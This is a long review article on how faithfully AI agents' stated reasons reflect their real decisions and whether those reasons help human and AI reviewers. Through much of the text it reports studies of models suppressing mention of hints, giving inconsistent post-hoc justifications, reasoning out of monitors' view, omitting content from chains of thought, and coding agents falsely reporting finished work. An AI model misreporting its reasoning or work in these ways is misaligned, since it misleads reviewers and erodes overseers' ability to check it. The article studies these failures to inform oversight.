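Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted this share better than its size did. Across the models, the share was only 53.9% when the hint was somebody's opinion and 35.5% when it appealed to the model's consistency.

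Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which the contrast was even larger. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If design tasks follow the same pattern, an agent may never tell reviewers that it copied sensible database code from a nearby file, because that code is in effect a helpful hint.

In a keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged an influence in about 87.5% of their thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress any mention of it in their answers. The gap could also arise without suppression, because a final answer is much shorter and leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer misses most of the acknowledgements. Pull requests and decision records resemble final answers in this respect, and stored coding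 sessions seldom include the thinking text.

All these percentages are rough. In earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three methods of deciding whether a model had acknowledged a hint gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on someone's opinion, some of the methods agreed with each other hardly more often than chance. Results for a single model also differ between studies. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 39% in Chen's study. The non-reasoning DeepSeek model did so only 7% of the time, so the reasoning models were a clear improvement on earlier models.

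### Contradictions without a planted hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on ordinary questions without planted hints, which may be rare in real tasks. It used 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of the things compared. In each pair, the right answer was yes to one question and no to the other.

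One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River, in India, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the example they print, its explanation was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river, but when the researchers asked whether it was, the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time its explanation was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Someone who read only one of these explanations might find it persuasive.

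The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other, and if its errors fitted a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4% and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to think before answering, was unfaithful on two pairs, or 0.04%. For the eight models with the lowest rates, about a quarter of the unfaithful pairs no longer met the criteria when the researchers collected more answers.

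Some models changed the facts instead of the argument. They gave different release dates for the same film in response to the two questions, so that the same answer seemed right both times. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that the wording of a question might affect which facts a model recalls, in which case the explanation could accurately show how the model reasoned from wrong facts. But they also found signs of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began, which suggests that the models sometimes built an argument for an answer they already favoured.

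Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate is much lower here than in Chen's test, where it failed to mention the hint in 75% of the answers that a hint had changed. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Chen's team counted only those changed answers, while Arcuschin's counted all pairs, and in most pairs the model had no strong leaning that its explanation could omit.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers directly compared a model's explanation with its internal computation. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method justifies the answer, but the model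 had not used it. It had learned to explain addition from text written by people, which does not describe how a neural network adds.

### A decision with costs and risks

A design decision weighs one advantage against another, unlike a question in geography or arithmetic, which has a right answer. The closest test of such a decision is *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), which put four models in charge of launching a system in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. A model could launch at once or first inspect evidence about safety, and had to explain its decision in three to five sentences. The scenarios varied the cost of inspecting, the likelihood and severity of a problem, and how the evidence was presented. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and halting scored 0.

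Nearly all the explanations, including 92% to 100% of those for inspecting, used the language of expected value, which multiplies each possible gain or loss by its probability. Suppose inspecting deducts 60 points, any problem would make the launch fail, and finding the problem and halting saves 150 points. If the chance of a problem is 10%, inspecting saves an average of 15 points, which is less than the 60 deducted. If the chance is 70%, it saves an average of 105. A model that really calculated expected values would therefore launch at once in the first case and inspect in the second.

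Tafveez took cases in which the models had declined to inspect, changed one condition at a time, and counted how often they changed their minds:

| Change to the scenario | Share of decisions that switched to inspecting |
|---|---|
| Inspecting becomes free | 91–100%, depending on the model |
| The possible problem becomes more severe | 79–100%, depending on the model |
| The chance of a problem rises to 70% | o3 9%, GPT-5.5 19%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%, Claude Opus 4.8 66% |

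Cost and severity clearly affected the models' choices. Probability mattered much less, at least for three of the models, although they often cited it. How the scenario presented the evidence, for example as a named report or as scattered background records, could strongly affect close decisions, but the explanations rarely mentioned it.

The percentages come from cases chosen because a change might matter, so they do not show how often each factor decides a choice in general. Some of the failures to switch may also have been sensible, since a minor problem need not stop a launch, however likely it is. Still, the pattern suggests that a reason given in a decision record may not have affected the decision. An agent could write that it rejected the cache because traffic will probably stay low, when it would have rejected it just as firmly if the traffic forecast had been high.

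### Models that report their reasons correctly

Models can report some of their reasons quite well. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented decision-makers. Each decision-maker weighed five attributes, such as ceiling height for one who chose between flats, and the weights were set at random. The models saw examples of the choices but never the weights. The researchers then used new choices to work out which weights the models had learned, and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

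The reported weights had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Common sense could not have produced this result, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The same models without the special training scored close to 0. Training the models on examples of correct reports then raised the correlation to about 0.75, even for decision-makers who did not appear in those examples. For preferences the models had before the experiment, it raised the correlation from under 0.5 to about 0.7.

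A correlation of 0.75 means that the reports account for a little over half of the variation in the real weights. That makes them useful, but their errors could still change a decision. In the web shop's weighted table, raising the weight of speed from 1 to 3 made the cache win. Plunkett and colleagues also asked for the weights directly and supplied the list of attributes. A model that can rate the importance of ceiling height when asked may still not mention, unprompted, that it copied the nearest file. The training that gave the models their preferences might also have taught them to describe those preferences, so the researchers do not claim that the models introspected.

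*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, treats chain of thought as a scratchpad for what a model needs to write down. A model can take in "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)" at once, without writing about it. If the clue is a puzzle, the model has to work on it somewhere, and the scratchpad is the obvious place.

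METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty for mathematics problems that the models could not otherwise solve. One was a fake commit message that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that a model could not use without written reasoning. Only three were plausible cases of the model neither showing its main steps nor mentioning the clue. Chen's test is stricter because it requires the model to mention that it used the clue, and by that standard the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues.

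METR also gave another model, o3, the problems and the chains of thought but not the clues, and asked it whether the solver had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It did nearly as well on easy clues that the solver had not mentioned. This is impressive, but the task was probably easier because the problems were mathematical. A correct answer to a very hard problem is suspicious if it comes without proper working, whereas a short paragraph justifying the choice of a database looks complete whether or not it reflects what the agent did.

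METR's argument suggests that an agent's chain of thought will usually show how it worked out the yearly cost of three caches for the web shop from their price lists, because that calculation takes several steps. The argument gives much less assurance that the chain of thought will show a preference for familiar code, because the agent needs no intermediate steps to act on one.

### What newer models leave unwritten

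The models METR studied were from 2025, and newer ones can do more without writing out their reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It reports that several of the properties that let an overseer follow a model's behaviour are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

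The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had previously tested could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty and do not translate directly into design work, but they show that a model can now do more of its reasoning without writing it down. That may well include comparing three places to keep sessions.

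AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. This shows that a model can omit a reason on request, for example when a developer asks it not to mention a weakness, but the report has no figures on how often models do so unprompted in normal use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic language models and some design changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains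 of thought as they grow more capable.

A model's internal states can also reveal an influence that its written reasoning doesn't mention. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 used tools that read these states, and an AI judge scored whether the model treated a situation as a test and let this affect what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit's transcripts reached the level at which the readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The scores also don't show how often the model mentioned the test in writing. If an agent added a cache to a web shop partly because it thought the task was a test, a maintainer would look for the reason in the shop's traffic instead.

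### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own faults. After its main answer, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubtful judgements. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

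In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. A hurried grader might have accepted the labels. In the confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so it partly depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to admit more than a fifth of its faults. OpenAI says almost all of these failures to admit a fault happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake.

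The researchers also trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool. Its main answers got worse as they got better at fooling the grader, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI argues that this happened because a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. The experiment was small, and OpenAI presents it as a proof of concept.

In a confession, an agent reports whether it followed its instructions, which is only part of design rationale. If the web shop's team had told the agent to compare at least two options and measure both, a confession could reveal that it had measured neither. Without such an instruction, an agent that copied the nearest code would have no violation to report. To learn how a model arrived at an answer, OpenAI looks to the model's chain of thought instead.

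### People misreport their reasons too

Human designers' explanations can also be wrong. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and offer plausible ones instead. In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. The experiment closely resembles Turpin's, with position as the biasing feature.

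In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why the person had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

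Both experiments used quick choices with little at stake. Someone who had spent a week arguing for a database would surely notice if someone recorded that they had argued for a cache. People also report the factors in a decision more accurately when they weighed them deliberately. Plunkett and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the weights people reported correlated at about 0.80 with the weights behind their decisions, the highest correlation anyone has found. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained came close to that.

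A colleague's account is therefore fallible in some of the same ways as a model's, and reviewers should not compare agents with an imaginary engineer who always knows the reasons for a decision. But reviewers have usually had years to learn how far to trust a colleague, and they can infer little about a language model's blind spots from that person's. Developers also replace a model every few months, and Young's results show how much disclosure can vary from one model to the next.

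### Explanations that win approval

Training could push models towards giving reasons that please a reviewer. For example, a model might explain putting sessions in the database by saying that it copied the first file it opened, or by citing the lookup time, the restart requirement and the price of a cache. A person or program grading the answers can't see what produced the choice, and will probably prefer the second explanation because it sounds more competent. Training then makes that kind of explanation more common without necessarily changing how the model chooses.

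This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone. In OpenAI's account of confessions, the general difficulty is that a single reward has to combine correctness, helpfulness, style and what users like. Some training data reward a confident guess more than an admission of doubt, and too much weight on users' preferences can make a model overly agreeable. For similar reasons, many researchers consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on the content of their chains of thought. Plunkett and colleagues write that these researchers worry it would give the models an incentive to deceive.

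The most direct evidence comes from Chua and Evans, who found signs in an additional experiment that reward models make responses less faithful. A reward model is a program that learns which answers people or other graders prefer and then scores another model's outputs during training. Chua and Evans think this effect may help explain why ordinary models described the influence of cues far less often than reasoning models did.

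Other results show that training models to please users is not the only cause of unfaithful explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues tested a model, Llama 3.1 70B, that had been trained only to predict text. It was unfaithful on 3.25% of pairs, against 2.09% for a later version that was also trained to please users. Models can evidently learn to supply plausible arguments from human writing alone, since it contains many of them.

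Rewarding only the result does not produce honest explanations either. According to Young, Chen's team found that reinforcement learning on outcomes improved disclosure modestly and then stopped helping. When models learned to exploit a hint for a higher score, they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. An outcome reward does not depend on whether the explanation is truthful, even if it does not favour a flattering account. The confession experiment suggests that honesty improves when the reward depends on it. None of these studies trained an agent on reviewers' opinions of its design rationale, so the effect on decision records is a reasonable inference from related evidence.

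### From short tests to long tasks

A multiple-choice test is easy to interpret because the researcher planted the cause, a hint that points to one of four possible answers. The model can disclose the hint in one sentence. But an agent deciding where to store sessions may read 30 files, run several commands and rule out options one at a time. Many small influences may contribute to its choice, and no one has a list of them to check the explanation against.

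The disclosure rates can't be applied directly to design decisions, because they cover only cases in which a hint changed the answer, and nobody knows how often something similar decides a design. If an incidental detail decided one design choice in ten and the agent mentioned it 40% of the time, 6% of its records would omit the real cause. If such details decided half of the choices, 30% of the records would omit it.

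The kinds of omission probably carry over better to coding tasks. Models in these experiments did not mention the influence of other people's opinions, the order of a question or the way a scenario presented its evidence. Coding tasks contain all three, such as a developer's stated preference, the order in which the agent opens files, and whether a price appears in a prominent document or an old chat. These influences can affect a choice without any written reasoning, so METR's reassuring result does not cover them.

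A long task also makes the agent's explanation easier to check, because the trace shows whether the agent took the measurements it cites. But a measurement in the trace proves only that the agent had the information, not that the information led to its choice. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) checks whether individual claims in coding agents' reasoning are correct and whether wrong ones affect the code. It cites work by Bouzenia and Pradel, who found that agents' thoughts and actions sometimes did not match in failed runs.

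Changing one condition and comparing the results is much harder in a long task. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied agents that operate web pages and found that clean comparisons are rarely possible, because each run follows its own sequence of pages and decisions. When the researchers removed the option an agent had chosen, the new run diverged from the original within one step. Sometimes changing the list of options had no effect because the chosen item also appeared in the agent's history.

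*Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes replacing one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and running the agent again from that point, letting the later steps change. In the web shop, researchers could replace "The cache costs 60 dollars a month" with "The cache is free" and see whether the agent still chose the database. If it did, the price was probably not the deciding reason. However, the agent might look up the price again later and find the real figure, so the researchers would have to find every place in the files where it could do so.

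## Do explanations help reviewers catch bad choices?

An agent's reasons help a reviewer if they lead the reviewer to accept fewer bad choices or reject fewer good ones, without making the other mistake more often. Accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance, and a convincing explanation can make it worse.

### Why trust is the wrong measure

Many studies ask people whether they trust or like an explanation. This is easier to measure than whether the explanation improves their decisions, but the answers can mislead. Programmers in *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) found AI-written versions of Python's error messages easier to read than the originals, but they did not fix significantly more bugs or fix them significantly faster. Among people who read chains of thought containing errors in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), those with more trust in the model tended to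 notice fewer of the errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer.

It is also misleading to count only the good choices that people accept. Suppose two equally skilled reviewers each judge the same 100 design choices, of which 50 are good and 50 are bad. Only one of them sees the agent's reasons:

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Good choices accepted | 35 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
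| Bad choices accepted | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 65 of 100 | 65 of 100 |

The reasons led the second reviewer to accept seven more good choices and seven more bad ones. This reviewer may feel better informed but is no more able to tell good choices from bad.

Even the number of correct decisions can mislead if most of the choices are good. If 90 of the 100 were good and the reviewers accepted good and bad choices at the same rates as before, the reasons would raise the number of correct decisions from 69 to about 80, but a reviewer who accepted everything without looking would get 90 right.

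### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in earlier research. Several studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice, but the system was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the system's help, while the system alone was 87% accurate. The explanations may have improved decisions only by persuading people to follow the system's advice more often.

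Bansal's team therefore chose questions on which the AI system was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. Some saw the system's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had most influenced the answer.

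People and the system together did better than either alone, but the explanations added no significant benefit. They often made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In a pilot study, this effect was weaker when the highlighting showed the evidence for both answers, perhaps because it reminded people to consider the alternative. This weakly supports recording rejected options. When the researchers showed evidence for the alternative only when the system was unsure, people's accuracy did not improve significantly.

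### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Explanations sometimes reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that this depends on the effort needed to do the task and to check the explanation. The study used mazes, with explanations that highlighted a path. Solving a large maze is slow, but anyone can quickly see whether a highlighted path runs through a wall.

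*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. It lists 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and the AI system together did better than either alone. They also did better together in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three they did so even without the explanations.

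The striking pattern in Fok and Weld's list is a good reason to take the theory seriously, but the list is not an independent test. They decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they were classifying experiments whose results were already known. Both had worked on Bansal's study.

One of Fok and Weld's untested predictions applies to design decisions. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest. A highlighted path to one exit proves that people can reach it, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect this explanation to help little, whereas the shortest paths to all three exits would let people compare them. Likewise, a reviewer can confirm that a database lookup takes 4 milliseconds without learning whether the database is a better choice than a cache. To judge that, the reviewer needs each option's lookup time and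 price, and may still have to think of an option the agent missed.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld think it matters less whether the explanation is faithful. They also object to judging people's reliance on an AI system only by whether its advice turned out to be right. A reviewer who approves the database after seeing good measurements has made a sensible decision, even if the shop's traffic unexpectedly triples a month later. Experiments avoid this difficulty by using questions with known answers, but many design choices have no known answer.

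### Explanations of wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the kind of explanation that language models usually give, which is a justification and not necessarily a faithful explanation. In their experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from an invented AI system, which was wrong half the time. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table gives the share of participants who agreed with the system:

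| The response contained | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only an answer | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| An explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with the system's answers, both right and wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers do not report that difference as significant. Sources worked better, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, since a source gives people something to check. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the system was wrong, those who did open one got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them.

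Some explanations contradicted the answers they were supposed to support. One response said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations had this flaw, and the researchers had not introduced it deliberately, so something else about those three questions may have made people doubtful.

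Participants often agreed with wrong answers even without an explanation, partly because the researchers chose questions for being ones most people get wrong. The differences between the rows are more informative, but they apply to code review only if reviewers depend on the agent's text as heavily as these participants, who could not search for the answers themselves. A reviewer who knows the project and runs the code depends on that text much less, while a maintainer who merges an agent's change within a minute is closer to the participants' position.

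### Programmers who judge AI-written code

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment with programmers. An assertion is a line of code that stops a program with an error if a stated condition is false. Programmers can use one to check the result of a function, a small unit of code that does one job. A wrong assertion may reject a correct result.

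The researchers gave each of 26 short Python functions a correct and an incorrect assertion, both written by a language model. They recruited 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, and asked each to judge ten assertions. Some assertions came with an English comment explaining what they checked. The comment could be exact, too strict, incomplete or wrong.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. For example, one function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Its incorrect assertion looks reasonable but rejects some correct results when the first list contains the same number twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it realised it was wrong. Across the whole experiment, more experienced programmers did no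 better.

Even exact comments did not significantly help programmers judge the assertions. Incomplete comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, were the most worrying. Programmers who read them judged 54% of the assertions correctly, compared with 63% for those who saw no comment. That difference was not statistically significant, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Programmers were also significantly more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99).

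An exact comment restates the assertion in English, so it may be easier to read, but it gives the programmer no independent evidence to check the assertion against. A correct result that the assertion rejects would show that the assertion is wrong. Ten more developers thought aloud as they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example that made it fail, usually to confirm a mistake they already suspected.

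These comments explained what a line of code checks, not why someone chose a design, and the functions were much simpler than most changes agents make. The models that wrote the assertions and comments are also old. The result about incomplete comments would apply to design rationale if reviewers treat the reasons they read as the full list of what matters. For example, a reviewer who reads that server memory offers the fastest lookups at no extra cost might approve storing sessions there without asking what happens to them when the server restarts.

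### Reviewers who receive AI advice

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, studied advice about code that somebody else had written. Their 34 participants, about half of whom worked as developers, each reviewed nine real changes to an open-source Python project. For every change, GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting it, with one of three amounts of explanation:

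| What participants saw | Average trust, out of 5 | Agreed with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and review comments | 3.77 | 89% |
| The same, plus explanations attached to lines of code | 3.99 | 77% |

Participants trusted the AI most when they saw the most detailed explanations, but they agreed with it most often when they saw only the review comments. A researcher who relied on a trust questionnaire would therefore have picked the wrong version as the most persuasive. Only two differences were statistically significant. Compared with a bare recommendation, detailed explanations earned more trust and review comments produced more agreement. Because of a mistake in the randomisation, some changes appeared more often with one amount of explanation than with another.

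Only participants looking at the detailed explanations expressed disagreement with the AI's reasoning or doubt about it. One noticed that the argument seemed to contradict the recommendation. Gao and colleagues suggest that detail gives reviewers more to dispute. That would be valuable if the AI were wrong, but in this experiment its recommendation always matched the project's real decision, so disagreeing with it always counted as an error. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations help reviewers catch bad advice. The researchers propose a follow-up with some wrong recommendations.

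AI advice can also affect where reviewers look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code, some of it with the help of a ChatGPT review. They kept 89% of the issues it listed and concentrated on the parts of the code it mentioned. They did not find more high-severity problems than when they reviewed without help. An agent's rationale could have a similar effect. A reviewer who reads that the cache costs too much may check its price and never ask whether the 5-millisecond limit makes sense.

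Some experiments measure only whether programmers use AI-written code. Kaufman and colleagues cite *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) as evidence that comments can make programmers more likely to adopt it. Higher adoption alone doesn't show whether programmers recognise more good code or accept more code, good or bad.

### AI reviewers

Teams increasingly use language models as reviewers, and researchers can test them on far more code changes than people would have time to read. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six models review coding agents' attempts to fix real problems in open-source software. The projects' official tests, hidden from both the agents and the reviewers, determined which fixes were defective.

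Most of the defects were omissions, which are hard to see in a list of changes. In one case, the agent had to make a program reject any value other than True or False. Its code looked right and came with a test, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the program still accepted 1. The smallest reviewer accepted all nine omissions in the first set of 32 cases when it saw only the changed code.

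The researchers then gave the reviewers an organised summary of the changes, the requirements and what might be missing, without checking whether any of it was true. With this summary, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective fixes in the first 32 cases but also rejected 86% of the good ones. The summary had the opposite effect to a persuasive explanation, leading the reviewer to reject most fixes, but like the explanation it did little to help the reviewer tell good fixes from bad ones.

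Results from the official tests did help. On 122 further cases, five of the six reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer good fixes with these results than with the unchecked summary. GPT-4.1 had caught 69% of the defects and rejected 62% of the good fixes with the summary, but judged every case correctly with the test results. The improvement is less impressive because the same tests had determined which fixes counted as defective, so the reviewer only had to read the result. Still, it shows that even a weak reviewer can make good use of decisive evidence, though such evidence is often missing in real projects.

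The text that accompanies a change can also sway AI reviewers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on models that look for security flaws. One study gave eight models notes saying, for example, that an earlier analysis had marked a piece of code as safe. Much like the reasons in the invented table above, the notes mainly changed how readily the models reported a flaw, not how well they distinguished safe code from unsafe. In another study, researchers repeatedly rewrote the information attached to pull requests until AI reviewers missed 32 of 33 real flaws. But a third study, which tested leading models on 100 samples, found that misleading comments had no significant effect.

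An honest description of the problem that code is meant to solve can make AI reviewers more accurate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025), models consistently did better when they received such a description. This is compatible with the research on misleading notes. Reviewers can check code against a requirement such as "sessions must survive a restart", but an assurance such as "this code is safe" encourages them not to check.

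Even a reviewer who checked every statement in an agent's reasoning would miss some defects. In a third of the failed changes examined in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, the researchers could not trace any defect to a false claim in the agent's chain of thought. Some of these defects were in edits the agent never discussed, and others were in edits that contradicted its reasoning. Pull request descriptions are usually much shorter than chains of thought, so they probably reveal even fewer defects.

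None of these experiments directly tested whether an agent's reasons for its design choices help a human reviewer reject bad choices. Treude plans a closer test, in which developers will review an agent's changed code either alone or with the original request, a short rationale, or the full record of the session. The test will measure how many defects they find, how many false alarms they raise, and whether they accept the right changes. It could detect overreliance only if some of the bad changes came with a convincing rationale.

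## How can a reviewer check a rationale written by an agent?

A short rationale can mix measurements, forecasts, opinions and an account of the agent's own work. Someone who reads it as a whole can only decide whether it sounds right, but a reviewer who takes it apart can check most of its claims. The right check depends on what the claim is about:

| What the claim is about | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
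| The system | "A database lookup takes 4 milliseconds." | Measure it |
| The agent's own work | "I timed all three options." | Look in the trace |
| The future | "Traffic will not double this year." | Set a condition for revisiting the decision |
| What matters | "Saving 3 milliseconds is worth 60 dollars a month." | Ask the person who owns the requirement |

### What each check involves

Reviewers often have to measure performance themselves because the agent reports no figures. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 pull requests in which agents tried to improve performance with 1,130 by people. In both groups, about half of the pull requests that reported validation gave no performance figure. Agents used benchmarks less often than people did (46% against 57%) and relied more on reasoning about the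 code, although the difference in benchmark use had mostly disappeared by June 2026.

Rerunning the agent's own test is not always enough. If the agent's script timed lookups in an empty table, running it again would repeat the mistake. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an AI verifier instructed to work out the expected answer from the specification, without copying the agent's method. For each requirement, the verifier must report the test it ran and the result.

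A reviewer can check an agent's claim about its own work by finding the command and its result in the trace. The reviewer also needs to check the order of events, because the agent may have changed the code after testing it. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the final file differed from every version the model had run. The researchers found that the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

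An agent can also cite a real result that came from the wrong version of the code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that submitted a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy", relying on a health check of an older version.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps that the researcher could check, so the errors above do not mean that agents usually skip their tests.

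Nobody can confirm a prediction when the agent makes it, but a reviewer can check the evidence behind it, such as last year's traffic. The team can then agree to reopen the decision if, for example, database lookups take more than 4.5 milliseconds in a monthly test. The record should name the person or program responsible for running that test.

Whoever is responsible for a requirement should judge what matters. Models are a poor substitute for that person. In the study by Su and colleagues, models were less accurate at checking decisions that depended on knowledge of the organisation. Asking the person responsible can also reveal that a requirement is out of date, which testing would not show.

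One sentence may need several checks. Whether "We chose the cache because the database was too slow" is true depends on how fast the database is, how fast it has to be, and whether its speed was the reason for the choice. None of the checks in the table can establish the last of these.

### A record with two false claims

Suppose that the web shop's team gives the session-storage task to an agent, which writes the code for a separate cache and leaves this record:

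> Decision: We will keep sessions in a separate cache.
>
> Reasons: The database was too slow. I tested all three options. Sessions must survive a restart.

The reviewer times database lookups at 4 milliseconds, under the limit of 5, so the database was fast enough. The trace contains a timing test of the cache but not of the database or server memory, so the agent tested only one of the three options. The shop's manager, who set the requirements, confirms that sessions must survive a restart.

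The true claim rules out storing sessions in server memory, but not in the database, where they would also survive a restart of the web server. Without the two false claims, the record gives no reason to prefer the cache to the database.

Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports that coding agents wrote about their work in public projects. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and 100 of those reports (23% of all those checked) contained at least two.

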